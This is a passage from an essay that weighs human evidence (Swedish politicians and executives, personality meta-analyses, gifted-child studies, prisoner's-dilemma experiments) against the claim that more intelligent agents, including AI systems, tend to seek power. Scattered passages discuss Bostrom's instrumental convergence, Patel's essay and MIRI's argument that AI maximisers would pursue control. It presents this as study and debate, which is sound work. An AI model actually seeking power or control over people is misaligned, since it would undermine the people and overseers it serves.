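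Swedish mayors and members of parliament scored above average on the cognitive test, although economists had reasons to expect politicians to be less able than average, since able people can usually earn more elsewhere. Mayors averaged 0.68 SD above the population and members of parliament 0.84 SD, which is higher than about 80% of men. Grace's impression that elected representatives are only slightly more intelligent than average is therefore a little too low for Sweden, at least above the level of ordinary councillors.

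To test whether politicians score well only because they come from privileged homes, Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their own siblings. The gap in cognitive scores between politicians and their siblings was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population. For leadership scores, which psychologists gave after an interview, it was 78% as large. Most of the advantage therefore belonged to the individual rather than the family. Politicians' fathers also had incomes much like the population's, whereas the fathers of doctors and large-company CEOs were richer than average.

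Comparing losing and winning candidates helps to separate who stands from who wins. Dal Bó and colleagues constructed an "earnings score", which covers women as well as men and compares a person's income with that of others of the same sex and similar age, education, type of work and municipality. On this measure, candidates for municipal councils who failed to win a seat averaged 0.19 SD above the population, while those who won averaged 0.58 SD. Mayors averaged 1 SD above the population and members of parliament 1.4 SD. If about a quarter of candidates won, candidates as a whole were roughly 0.3 SD above average, so most of the advantage of mayors and members of parliament came from selection after they had decided to stand.

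Much of that selection happens inside parties. Swedish parties rank their candidates on a list, and seats almost always go to those at the top. Candidates ranked first were more able than those in any lower place, and ability mostly declined down the list. The pattern was stronger where elections were closer, which suggests that parties choose more carefully when they might lose.

These results are consistent with ability being weakly linked to wanting office and more strongly linked to getting it. But standing for office is a rough measure of wanting it, because someone low on a party's long list may have agreed to stand as a favour to the party.

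Candidates' motives are also hard to infer from who stands. Most councillors keep their ordinary jobs and receive only small payments for attending meetings. Even in local parties with almost no chance of filling a full-time post, politicians were considerably more intelligent than the average resident. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that many able people must have strong reasons other than money for entering politics. Interviews in Sweden suggest that these reasons include concern about policy and enjoying the company of other people in politics. People who want to change policy do want some power, at least as a means, but this is very different from wanting to control people for its own sake. Money matters too, since the most senior politicians were more able in municipalities that paid mayors more relative to local earnings.

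Birth order is weak evidence that something besides ability affects who enters politics. Politicians are more often first-born than their siblings are, yet Dal Bó and colleagues found only marginal differences in ability between first-born and later-born people. *Big Brother Sees You, but Does He Rule You?* (Oskarsson, Dawes and colleagues, 2021) describes a theory that first-born children develop skills and attitudes that help them stay dominant over their siblings, and that these may later affect their political engagement. The birth-order pattern is indirect evidence about ambition, which psychologists usually measure with questionnaires.

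### Authority, trust and reasoning ability

If mayors and large-company CEOs are on average no more intelligent than doctors, reasoning ability may not be the main source of power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument in a May 2026 essay, *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He says that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, as it is commonly defined, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it instead means skill at abstract reasoning, the most powerful people clearly don't have the most of it.

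Patel attributes the mistake partly to games such as Go and Diplomacy, which reward strategic reasoning but leave out most of what produces power in real life. He argues that power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together. In his view, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate and that government gives him authority, and his brain would not make him as powerful without the office. Patel thinks intelligence matters more to the success of societies than to the success of individuals.

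He also suggests that extreme power might be less correlated with abstract reasoning than with height. The Swedish data do not support this for executives, since cognitive ability had more than twice the weight of height in predicting who became a CEO. But the noncognitive score had nearly twice the weight of cognitive ability, which supports his broader point that other qualities matter more than abstract reasoning. The data do not cover the heads of state he has in mind, who are too few and too rarely tested for a similar comparison.

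An obvious reply to Patel is that a trait can matter a great deal even if the most powerful person doesn't have the most of it. Height is a huge advantage in basketball, even though most professional players are not among the tallest people in the world. When success depends on several traits and on luck, the winners will usually be good at many things without being the best at any.

In the data from Adams and colleagues, the 148 men who ran large companies had an average IQ of about 116. If the posts had gone strictly to the men with the highest cognitive ability, the average would have been about 159, assuming IQ follows a bell curve, so cognitive ability was far from decisive. But a quarter of the 148 came from the top 7.5% of men in cognitive ability, and only a twentieth came from the bottom 46%. A man in the top group was therefore about 30 times as likely to run a large company as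 a man in the bottom group. The exact ratio is uncertain because a twentieth of 148 is only about seven people.

The reply therefore refutes the argument that reasoning ability hardly matters because the most powerful people are not geniuses, but it does not refute Patel's claim about how power works. Boards and owners appointed most of these executives, and parties and voters chose the politicians. Ability may have helped them because it led other people to trust them with authority. We cannot tell from the records how much power a very able person could gain without that trust, although leaders who stay on after their terms end show that people can keep power after losing the consent that gave it to them.

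Patel notes that developers now make AI systems more capable mainly by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, which he thinks have little to do with gaining power. He accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives, but he expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else commercially, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of his essay replied that one AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's social intuition, and have thousands of copies working together. Such combinations are uncommon in people. Dal Bó and colleagues found that cognitive and leadership scores correlated at only 0.34 among Swedish men, so a man two standard deviations above average in cognitive ability would on average be about 0.7 standard deviations above average in leadership.

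## Questionnaires on ambition, dominance and manipulation

To find out whether more intelligent people want power more, psychologists compare intelligence test scores with measures of personality. This is the most direct evidence on the question, because tax records and lists of office-holders show who gained money or authority but not who wanted it. Nearly all the correlations are small, and some are negative.

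### How psychologists measure the motive

Most studies ask people to rate how well statements describe them. Scales for dominance and assertiveness include statements about taking charge of groups, speaking up and liking to direct others. Ambition scales include statements about drive, competitiveness and the wish to succeed. Ambition is broader than a wish for power, since a dictionary definition cited by Jones (2017) also covers the desire to be successful or famous. A novelist who longs for fame may be very ambitious but have no interest in authority. Jones also suggests that the standard models of personality, which sort traits into a few broad groups, leave out important traits like ambition.

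The American psychologist David McClelland measured the "need for power" less directly, by asking people to write short stories about ambiguous pictures. Coders counted the passages in which a character tried to influence, control or impress someone, and the total was the writer's score. The writers do not know what the coders are looking for, so it is harder for them to hide the motive. But story scores usually correlate only weakly with questionnaire scores for the same motive, so the two methods may not measure the same thing.

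Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups in society ranking above others. It concerns domination more directly than ambition does, but it is an attitude to groups rather than a wish for personal power. A person can enjoy giving orders and still campaign for equality, or be glad that their own group ranks highest without wanting to lead.

### Ambition

In *On the Value of Aiming High* (2012), Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller studied ambition in 717 people from the Terman cohort, a group of American children chosen for their high IQs and followed for seven decades. They defined ambition as a persistent and general striving for success and accomplishment. Their measure combined a rating of each person's ambition, drive and willingness to work with answers about whether they had a definite purpose in life and what they saw as their best qualities and worst faults.

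General mental ability helped predict ambition, as did conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and the prestige of the parents' occupations. More ambitious people later got more education, more prestigious jobs and higher incomes. Everyone in the cohort had a high IQ, and this narrow range of scores probably weakened the link between ability and ambition, so the link could be stronger in the general population.

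Broader data also suggest that intelligence is only weakly related to ambition. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, pooled 78 samples with 46,473 people and found a correlation of 0.05 between general ability and ambition, or 0.06 after correcting for random error in the tests. They estimate that 80% of the corrected correlations across samples lie between -0.16 and 0.29, so abler people may be noticeably more ambitious on some scales or in some groups, and less ambitious in others.

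A correlation this small also means that ambition can explain little of why able people earn more. If ambition correlated at 0.3 with income, it would account for about 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 of the 0.20 correlation that Strenze found between ability and income. More than nine-tenths would have to come from something else, such as education or skill at the job.

### Dominance and assertiveness

Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, combined 272 samples totalling 162,636 people. They included only studies that used one of four well-known families of questionnaires, so that scales with the same name would contain the same questions. Stanek and Ones drew on a wider range of questionnaires and sorted the scales into categories themselves. This gave them far more data on some traits, but some of their categories mix dissimilar scales.

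The table shows how general ability correlates with the traits closest to a power motive and, for comparison, with interest in ideas. The NEO is a long-established questionnaire that measures five broad traits. The HEXACO measures six, including honesty-humility.

| Trait | Correlation with general ability | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 0.09 | 418,630 | Stanek and Ones |
| Assertiveness | -0.02 | 2,061 | Stanek and Ones |
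| Assertiveness (NEO) | 0.04 | 30,945 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Achievement striving (NEO) | -0.02 | 32,172 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Greed avoidance (HEXACO) | 0.06 | 29,846 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Modesty (NEO) | -0.08 | 28,635 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Modesty (HEXACO) | 0.01 | 29,846 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Openness to ideas (NEO) | 0.25 | 33,135 | Anglim and colleagues |

Dominance has the clearest positive link with intelligence, with a correlation of 0.09. At that correlation, people with an IQ of 130 would on average be at about the 57th percentile of dominance. About 3.4% of them would be more than 2 SDs above average, compared with 2.3% of the whole population.

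About 355,000 of the people in the dominance figure came from Project Talent, a 1960 survey of American high-school students. They apparently did not distort the average. *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* reports a correlation of 0.08 without them.

The link is weaker for fluid ability, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. Stanek and Ones found that fluid ability correlated at 0.05 with dominance, 0.00 with assertiveness and -0.03 with ambition. Fluid ability is closer to what Bostrom means by intelligence than vocabulary or general knowledge is. If intelligence in his sense made people want power more, fluid ability should correlate with these traits at least as strongly as general ability does.

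Even the small positive correlations may partly reflect confidence. Anglim and colleagues found that more intelligent people often rated themselves higher on individual questions about being capable, such as being good at asserting themselves or managing their lives. Someone who agrees that they are good at taking charge may be describing their skill more than a desire to take charge.

Ability seems to be more strongly linked to suitability for leadership than to the wish to lead. Stanek and Ones found a correlation of 0.22 between general ability and scales of managerial potential. The Swedish conscripts' leadership scores were also moderately correlated with their cognitive scores. So able people may be better at leading, or seem better to an interviewer, without being much more eager to lead.

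In these data, intelligence correlates more strongly with interest in ideas than with any other trait. The correlation is 0.25, several times as large as those for dominance, ambition or assertiveness. Interest in ideas could lead someone to seek power, for example to put a political theory into practice, but the scale's items cover enjoyment of intellectual questions, not control.

### Are manipulative people cleverer?

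People can also gain power by deceiving and exploiting others. Psychologists use the term "dark triad" for three personality traits that involve a disregard for other people. Machiavellianism involves being cold and manipulative towards others and having few moral standards. Narcissism involves feeling superior and wanting to dominate or impress. Psychopathy combines charm and deceit with a lack of remorse and, often, impulsive or criminal behaviour.

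Manipulativeness could plausibly rise or fall with intelligence. Intelligent people might manipulate others more because they can do it with less risk of damaging their relationships, which O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) call the "evil genius" hypothesis in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*. Under their "compensatory" hypothesis, less intelligent people might turn to manipulation because they cannot succeed in more respectable ways.

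Their meta-analysis supported neither. Across 48 samples with 10,313 people, the average correlations between ability and the three traits ranged from -0.05 to 0.03, and none was statistically significant. They left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, and almost all the studies came from the United States or Canada. Machiavellianism correlated with ability at about 0.08 among students and -0.04 among other people. O'Boyle and colleagues also suspected that the link might be stronger in jobs where success depends on handling people, but they lacked the data to test this.

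Michels (2022) reached the same overall conclusion in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a larger meta-analysis of 143 studies. The average correlations ran from -0.06 to 0.08, according to the website Clearer Thinking. The main exception was a small negative correlation between intelligence and the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy. Most of the data were on psychopathy, which had 192 results, while narcissism and Machiavellianism had 15 each.

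When a study used several tests of psychopathy, Michels preferred the Psychopathy Checklist, which a trained assessor completes from an interview and records of the person's past. The result for psychopathy therefore does not depend only on what manipulative people say about themselves. For Machiavellianism, Michels found no convincing evidence that high scorers on the existing tests plan carefully. The tests may measure cynicism more than the patient scheming the name suggests.

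Some evidence supports a link between Machiavellianism and reasoning. In preliminary findings reported in PsyPost's *Evil geniuses*, Christopher Kowalski of the University of Western Ontario and his colleagues found that people with higher fluid intelligence were more Machiavellian. Stanek and Ones found an average correlation of 0.15 between Machiavellianism and fluid ability, though from only three samples totaling 1,070 people. The correlation with inductive reasoning (finding the rule behind a pattern) was 0.10, from four samples totaling about 72,000 people.

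But their tables also include a broader category of scales on which a high score means not being manipulative. In 132 samples with about 123,000 people, these scales correlated at 0.06 with inductive reasoning, so people who described themselves as less manipulative tended to reason slightly better. Taken at face value, the two results point in opposite directions. The choice of scale probably matters more here than the number of people, and neither correlation is strong enough to support the idea of the evil genius.

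Clearer Thinking also tested its own sample of 701 people. IQ was almost unrelated to Machiavellianism (a correlation of -0.02) but correlated negatively with narcissism (-0.20) and sadism (-0.24). This sample is much smaller than those in the meta-analyses, which found no such link for narcissism.

### Prejudice and group hierarchy

Onraet and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of cognitive ability and social attitudes in *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-Wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice*. The average correlation between ability and prejudice was -0.19, and the links were strongest for authoritarianism and ethnocentrism. People with an IQ of 130 would therefore, on average, be less prejudiced than about 65% of the population. Since people high in social dominance orientation tend to be more prejudiced, this is indirect evidence that people with higher ability are less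 supportive of some groups ranking above others.

This correlation is larger than those for dominance or ambition, and it goes against the idea that intelligence makes people favour domination. But more intelligent people may know better which opinions are respectable, or have spent longer in universities, where prejudice is unpopular. A person can also seek control over others, as a party boss might, without being prejudiced or believing that any group deserves to rule.

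### What the questionnaires can miss

Intelligent people who want power may be better at hiding it than less intelligent people who want it. They have less reason to hide it in an anonymous study than in a job application, but they may still want to think well of themselves. Suppose the true correlation between ability and the wish for power is 0.3. For a questionnaire to show a correlation of only 0.05, people with an IQ of 130 would have to understate their wish for power by half an SD more than people of average intelligence do. That would be a lot of concealment, but it is possible.

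Abler people describe themselves as slightly less modest on the NEO, which makes it less likely that they are hiding their ambitions. The HEXACO result for greed avoidance is easier to doubt. Abler people scored slightly higher on this scale, which measures a lack of interest in wealth, luxury and status, but roughly 70% of those tested appear to have been job applicants, who had a reason to seem undemanding. Anglim and colleagues found that personality and intelligence were generally less closely related when people took the tests in settings such as job applications, so these settings may obscure real differences. Ratings by friends or colleagues would help, as O'Boyle and colleagues suggest for the dark triad, although a skilled manipulator might deceive the raters too.

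General samples also contain few extremely intelligent people. If the 46,473 people in the ambition data were typical of the population, only about 63 of them would have an IQ of 145 or higher. Even if everyone at that level were 2 SDs more ambitious than average, the overall correlation would rise by only about 0.01. The very brightest people could therefore have a strong drive for power even if the overall correlation is near zero.

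There is little sign of such a pattern, however. Anglim and colleagues tested for curved relations between ability and personality and found minimal evidence of them, although such a test is not very sensitive to differences in a tiny group at the top. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?*, which compares Mensa members with the general population, notes that earlier research has consistently linked giftedness to only two of the five broad traits. Gifted people tend to be more open to experience and less neurotic. Assertiveness is part of extraversion, which has shown no consistent link, though a broad trait can conceal differences in its parts.

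The same problem affects the study of extreme motives. Very few people would try to seize control of a country if they had the chance, and a questionnaire about leading meetings cannot identify them.

A more basic problem is that most of these scales measure whether people like power, whereas instrumental convergence predicts that they will seek it as a means to other goals. A doctor who wants to eradicate a disease may truthfully report that she doesn't enjoy directing people, yet spend years working her way up to head a health ministry because she needs its budget. She would score low on such a scale, even though she is the kind of agent Bostrom describes.

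Questions about behaviour should detect some of the power-seeking that is only a means to other goals. If more intelligent people more often saw that control would help them, they should more often take charge of groups, push for their own plans and compete for positions, whether or not they enjoyed it. Assertiveness scales include questions about this kind of behaviour, and their correlations with intelligence are close to zero. This counts against the idea that greater intelligence makes people noticeably more power-seeking in everyday life, even as a means.

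It is weaker evidence against the thesis itself. People of average intelligence already know that money and high office are useful, so a more intelligent person may have little left to learn about the advantages of power. Whether to pursue it then depends on the drawbacks, chances of success and competing values that Grace and Thorstad discuss. These questionnaires do not measure these factors.

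## Long-term studies of exceptionally gifted children

Long-term studies of gifted children select participants by test score, whereas studies of chief executives and politicians select people who have already succeeded. Researchers follow the children for decades and record what they do and achieve, as well as how they describe themselves. Because the samples include people who never gained any power, these studies can show how powerful able people usually become. They also include enough extremely able people to study.

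### Terman's study

The American psychologist Lewis Terman began the best-known long-term study of gifted children in 1921. He selected 1,528 children, mostly Californian, with IQs in about the top 1%, and he and his successors followed them into old age. By about 1950, roughly a quarter of the men, then around 40, had a doctorate or a degree in law or medicine, many times the usual share. Others had become policemen, seamen or filing clerks. Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller's study of ambition drew on this cohort.

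Terman relied mainly on teachers to nominate bright pupils, whom his assistants then tested one by one. Teachers probably overlooked some clever children who were poor, quiet or badly behaved, so the cohort may have had other advantages besides intelligence. The test also missed William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who scored too low to join the study and later won Nobel Prizes in Physics.

Terman also helped his subjects, for example by writing letters of recommendation, so part of their success may be due to him. The women's careers are weak evidence of how far ability could have taken them, because many professions were largely closed to women and about half of those in the study became housewives.

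### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) in 1971. It later moved to Vanderbilt University. According to Vanderbilt's *a constellation of talent* (2015), SMPY has five cohorts with more than 5,000 participants in total.

Stanley gave children of 12 or 13 the SAT, the American college entrance exam that most people take at about 17. Nearly all children in the top 1% would get almost everything right on a test designed for their age, so their scores would not distinguish the very able from the extraordinary. Their scores on the SAT are more spread out. Boys in the first cohort averaged 539 out of 800 in mathematics and girls 509. To join the third cohort, a child had to score at least 700 in mathematics or 630 in the verbal part before turning 13. About one child in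 10,000 could do this, which is as rare as an IQ of about 156.

Like Terman, Stanley wanted to help gifted children as well as study them, and SMPY encouraged fast-paced teaching. Its results therefore describe able people who had some extra support.

David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported on the first two cohorts in *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014). These 1,650 people had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning and were by then around 50. About 4.1% had tenure (a permanent post) at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at Fortune 500 or "name brand" companies, and 2.4% were attorneys at major firms or organisations. Around 8% held a patent, compared with about 1% of Americans.

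The third cohort did better still. In *Who Rises to the Top?*, Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013) followed up 320 of its members at about age 38, partly through Google searches. They found that 44% had a doctorate or a degree in medicine or law, compared with about 2% of the population, and that 7.5% already had tenure at a research-intensive university. Fourteen had founded companies, and one of these founders had raised more than $65 million from investors.

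SMPY's researchers surveyed the third cohort again in 2017–2018, when its members were about 50. The table compares them with the first two cohorts at a similar age. The percentages combine men and women.

| Outcome by about age 50 | Top 1% (1,159 people) | Top 0.5% (491 people) | Top 0.01% (334 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate, or degree in medicine or law | 30% | 39% | 53% |
| At least one patent | 5% | 13% | 16% |
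| Tenured at a research-intensive university | 3.4% | 5.1% | 10.8% |
| Attorney at a major firm or organisation | 2.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Top executive at a Fortune 500 company | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Medical leader, such as head of a major hospital division | 2.2% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Senior government post | 2.6% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

The share of executives in the first two cohorts is lower here than in the 2014 report because the table leaves out "name brand" companies that are not in the Fortune 500.

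These results are evidence against the idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold, such as an IQ of 120 or 130. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) reject that idea in a review of research since Terman. Lubinski repeats the point in a 2025 commentary, *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection*, which adds no new data. He writes that 12-year-olds who match the average college-bound school leaver on the SAT earn doctorates at 10 times the usual rate, and those who match the top 5% of school leavers do so at 20 times the usual rate. He also notes that the top 1% covers more than a third of the range of ability, so ability can vary widely within that group.

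The survey results may overstate the cohorts' success because successful people may be more willing to report on their lives. About 28% of the people the researchers sought in the first two cohorts and 31% in the third did not take part.

### Professions and positions of command

The table suggests that the most able people differ from the very able mainly in how often they enter research. The combined share of professors and attorneys rises from 5.5% in the top-1% cohort to 14.1% in the top-0.01% cohort. Executives, medical leaders and senior officials have more direct authority over other people, but their combined share hardly changes, at 5.3% in the first cohort, 6.3% in the second and 5.7% in the third. The different proportions of men in the cohorts do not explain this result, because the combined share among men alone is between 5.7% and 5.8% in all three.

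This comparison is rough. Only 19 people in the third cohort held one of these positions of command, so chance alone could have moved their share by 2 or 3 percentage points. The total also combines opposite trends, since top executives became more common as ability rose while senior officials became less common, though the third cohort included only eight executives and four officials. The categories are also imprecise. Senior government posts start at grade 14 of 15 on the main federal pay scale, and some people at that level are specialists with few staff, while a professor may run a large laboratory.

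Gifted people still reach the top of large companies far more often than others do, but the size of their advantage depends on how many people count as top executives. If each Fortune 500 company had 20 top executives aged 45 to 59, about one in 6,000 of the roughly 60 million Americans of that age would hold such a post, and members of the third cohort would be about 140 times as likely as others of their age to hold one. With 200 per company, they would be about 14 times as likely. Their roughly 27-fold advantage in earning a doctorate falls between these estimates, so the data do not show that extreme ability helps people less in business than in scholarship. About 94% of even this cohort held none of the three kinds of command post.

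Almost nobody in the third cohort appears to have reached high political office. The job titles listed by Kell and colleagues include a deputy assistant to the president of the United States, who advised on national policy, but no elected politician. We can learn almost nothing from that absence because the sample is so small. Congress has 535 voting members, or about one for every 450,000 American adults. Even if people in the third cohort were 100 times as likely as others to win a seat, we would expect only 0.07 members of Congress in a group of 320. A study of this size could not show how often geniuses become heads of government.

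Occupations are also a rough guide to motives. A professor may have wanted to run the university and lost to a rival, and an executive may have moved into management only because it paid better. Talent also influences the choice. Kell and colleagues found that people who scored higher on mathematical than verbal tests tended to enter science and engineering, while those with the opposite pattern tended towards the arts and humanities. A gifted mathematician may become a professor because she is best at mathematics, whether or not she wants power.

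Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2019), in *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence*, followed gifted 13-year-olds to age 50 and found that their early abilities and preferences predicted the fields in which some of them became eminent. This fits the questionnaire finding that able people differ from others more in their interest in ideas than in dominance. The result suggests that high ability helps people get further in whatever already interests them.

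People who choose research still have a use for power, since grant money is a form of it. Thirty-one members of the third cohort had received about $26 million in grants by age 33, and one of them had received $9 million. A scientist who competes for grants to hire staff and buy equipment is pursuing resources as a means, much as Bostrom would predict. But grants come with conditions, and someone else decides who gets them, so seeking them is very different from seeking domination.

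The setting may also have made these people less likely to seek authority. Most grew up in the United States, a rich country where a clever person can earn a good living and much respect in a laboratory or a software company. The same children might have sought authority more often in a country where the army or the ruling party controlled most of the good careers, but SMPY cannot test this.

### What gifted people want from life

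SMPY's researchers also asked participants what made their lives worth living. Between 60% and 75% of the men and women in the three cohorts mentioned family, and between 12% and 25% mentioned work. Family also came well ahead of work when participants said what mattered most for fulfilment.

The participants do not seem preoccupied with power in these answers, but we can't rule out that some wanted it. Someone who cares most about her children may also want to run a bank, and few people would tell a researcher that power makes life worth living. The published figures also include no comparison group of average ability, so we can't tell whether gifted people care more or less about work or family than other people do.

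Their working hours are more informative, because reaching a position of command usually takes long hours. Men in the first two cohorts said they had spent an average of 51 hours a week on work and career development over the previous 15 years, and women 40 hours. In the third cohort, the averages were 48 hours for men and 44 for women. The most able people therefore did not work much longer hours than the very able, although participants were recalling their hours from memory.

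The researchers also asked how many hours people would be willing to work in their ideal job. In the first two cohorts, 7% of men and 30% of women would not work even 40 hours a week. In the third, the figures were fewer than 10% of men and about 25% of women. Some participants would have worked far more than 40 hours, so the cohorts did include people with the drive for a demanding career.

Some survey questions came closer to measuring a desire for influence. In all three cohorts, men valued making an impact, earning a high income and taking risks more than women did. Men also agreed more strongly that society should invest in them because their ideas were better than most people's. The researchers reported these answers as differences between men and women, so the results do not show whether the desire for influence grows with ability.

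Participants who completed the first survey could keep a $20 gift card or donate the $20 to a scholarship fund for gifted children from poor families. Two-thirds donated it, as did about 70% in the later survey. The sums were small for people with high incomes, and the cause was close to their own experience.

### The brilliant roommate

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his website Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argues against the idea that intelligence leads to power-seeking. He describes a roommate who was the smartest person he had ever met but only lay around, smoked cannabis and played the online game World of Warcraft. He suggests that an AI might also do very little, except persuade people to bring it brownies. Cegłowski concludes that it is a mistake to assume that any intelligent agent will want to improve itself, let alone conquer the galaxy.

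Bostrom claims that many intelligent agents are likely to seek power, not that all do, so one such roommate doesn't refute him. To test his claim, we need to know how common such people are. SMPY suggests that they are unusual. In the third cohort, 83% of men and 69% of women were working full time at about age 50, and the men's median income was about three times that of American men overall.

The survey probably missed some idle people, since someone like the roommate might not bother to fill in a long questionnaire. But even if none of the 31% who did not take part worked full time, about 55% of the original cohort did.

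The professors and surgeons are better evidence for Cegłowski's argument than his roommate is. They had energy, ambition and great ability, yet most put their effort into work that gave them little authority over others. His argument is therefore stronger as a claim about the desire for control than as a claim about motivation in general, because an agent can work very hard at its goals and still show little interest in controlling others.

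The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a reply to the talk. MIRI accepts that people might be able to design AI systems that pursue limited tasks, and that humans are not maximisers, meaning agents that try to get as much as possible of one thing. But it argues that AI systems are unlikely to have limited ambitions by default, because a goal of maximising something is easier to specify than laziness. It adds that companies can profit from systems that solve more kinds of problems, but have no similar reason to build one that only plays World of Warcraft.

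The profit argument explains why companies would build capable systems better than it explains why those systems would want control. SMPY's participants are also capable across many kinds of problems, and employers pay them well, yet few hold positions of command. MIRI's case therefore rests mainly on the claim about maximisers. If that claim is right, gifted people's ambitions may be limited by competing wants, such as time with their families, that a maximiser would not have.

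## Cooperation experiments and crime records

Able people may choose not to seek power because they care more about other things, such as their families, or because the people they took it from would retaliate. Economists study the threat of retaliation with a game called the prisoner's dilemma, which tests one part of a power motive, the willingness to gain at someone else's expense.

Two players each choose to cooperate or to betray, without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets a reward, R. If both betray, each gets a smaller payoff, P. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets the highest payoff, T, and the victim gets the lowest, S. Each player therefore gets more by betraying, whatever the other does, although both get more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. This reasoning holds for players who meet only once, but if they may meet again, a victim can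 retaliate.

### When retaliation makes cooperation pay

Suppose that after each round there is a chance δ of another round with the same partner. Suppose also that each player cooperates until the other betrays, and then betrays in every later round. A player who keeps cooperating expects a total of

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who betrays now gets T once and P in every later round, which comes to T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that cooperation pays at least as well if

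R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is the betrayer's immediate gain, and the denominator is how far the betrayer's payoff drops when retaliation starts.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, set T at 50 points, R at 48, P at 25 and S at 12. The threshold is therefore 2/25, or 0.08. In their main experiment, published in a journal in 2019, the chance of another round was 0.75, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated could expect 192 points each, while a player who betrayed at the start and then faced retaliation could expect 125.

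### How cooperation diverged

The main experiment had 130 participants, nearly all students at the University of Warwick. On the first day they took a 30-puzzle test of abstract reasoning. Two days later the researchers put those who had scored above the median in one session and the rest in another, without telling them the basis for the split. Each person then played a long series of matches, each with a new anonymous partner from the same session.

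Both kinds of group at first cooperated at about the same rate. The rate then rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring groups but ended at about 40% in the low-scoring ones. Proto and colleagues estimated from the pattern of choices that 44% of the members of the low-scoring groups were betraying in every round by the last five matches. Those members earned about a fifth less than they would have earned by cooperating first and betraying only in retaliation.

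By contrast, when the chance of another round was 0.5, cooperation stayed low or declined in nearly all the groups and rose in only one high-scoring session, even though 0.5 is well above the threshold of 0.08. The threshold assumes that the partner is also willing to cooperate. Someone who cooperates first with a partner who always betrays gets 12 points in the opening round instead of 25. With these payoffs and a 0.75 chance of another round, cooperating first and then retaliating beats constant betrayal if at least 16% of partners do the same. The minimum rises to 38% when the chance is 0.5.

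High scorers therefore cooperated where it paid and mostly stopped where it paid less. In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups also did not differ detectably in how strongly they agreed that they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice.

Much of the gap came from small lapses. Proto and colleagues counted it as an error to betray a partner right after both had cooperated, because none of the strategies they identified made this profitable. Players made this error in only about 2.5% of the rounds where they could, but low scorers made it more often. Each lapse invited retaliation, and the damage accumulated over the session. The researchers compare these lapses to "goal neglect", in which a person can state a rule but fails to apply it.

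They also tried a game called the stag hunt, in which abandoning a cooperating partner brings no immediate gain. Both groups soon cooperated and kept doing so, and errors were not detectably related to test scores. So ability made a difference when a small immediate gain tempted players to give up a larger later one. The immediate gain from betrayal in the prisoner's dilemma was two points, worth less than a penny, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the same people would act if betrayal could win them a fortune or high office.

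### Mixed groups

Sessions that separate high scorers from low scorers cannot show whether cleverer people exploit less clever ones, so the researchers also ran mixed sessions. High scorers earned more than low scorers in these, but the gap had nearly closed by the end, which would be surprising if high scorers were learning to exploit their partners.

*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) examined mixed groups more closely with 214 people in Heidelberg. Low scorers did better in mixed groups than among themselves, while high scorers did worse. Over the first 20 matches, members of low-scoring groups earned about 5.6 points a round less than members of mixed groups, and members of high-scoring groups earned about 2.5 points more. The high-scoring groups' advantage later disappeared, but the low-scoring groups continued to earn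 less. Overall, average earnings were higher when the groups were mixed.

After a partner betrayed them, high scorers were also less likely to resume cooperating in mixed groups than in groups made up only of high scorers. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which players gradually adopt the strategies that earn most. One strategy, tit for tat, copies the partner's last move, so it returns to cooperation as soon as the partner does. A harsher one, the grim trigger, never cooperates again after a betrayal. The harshest is to betray in every round. Forgiving a betrayal raises a player's earnings if it restores cooperation, but it restores less as players make more mistakes in carrying out their plans, so harsher strategies then earn relatively more.

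High scorers in mixed groups could therefore have become harsher without wanting to dominate anyone. Their retaliation may even have helped their partners, since low scorers learned to cooperate faster in mixed groups than among themselves.

Neither study told players how their partner had scored. When Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) did so in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell, and high scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. They also used the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. When the two outcomes were not very unequal, high scorers who knew about their advantage tried to force the one they preferred, and coordination broke down more often.

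Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing able people seeking control. The prize was small and the attempt made coordination worse, so it is not a good example of successful domination. But it suggests that people may push harder to get their own way when they know they are more able than their partner.

### Games without a second round

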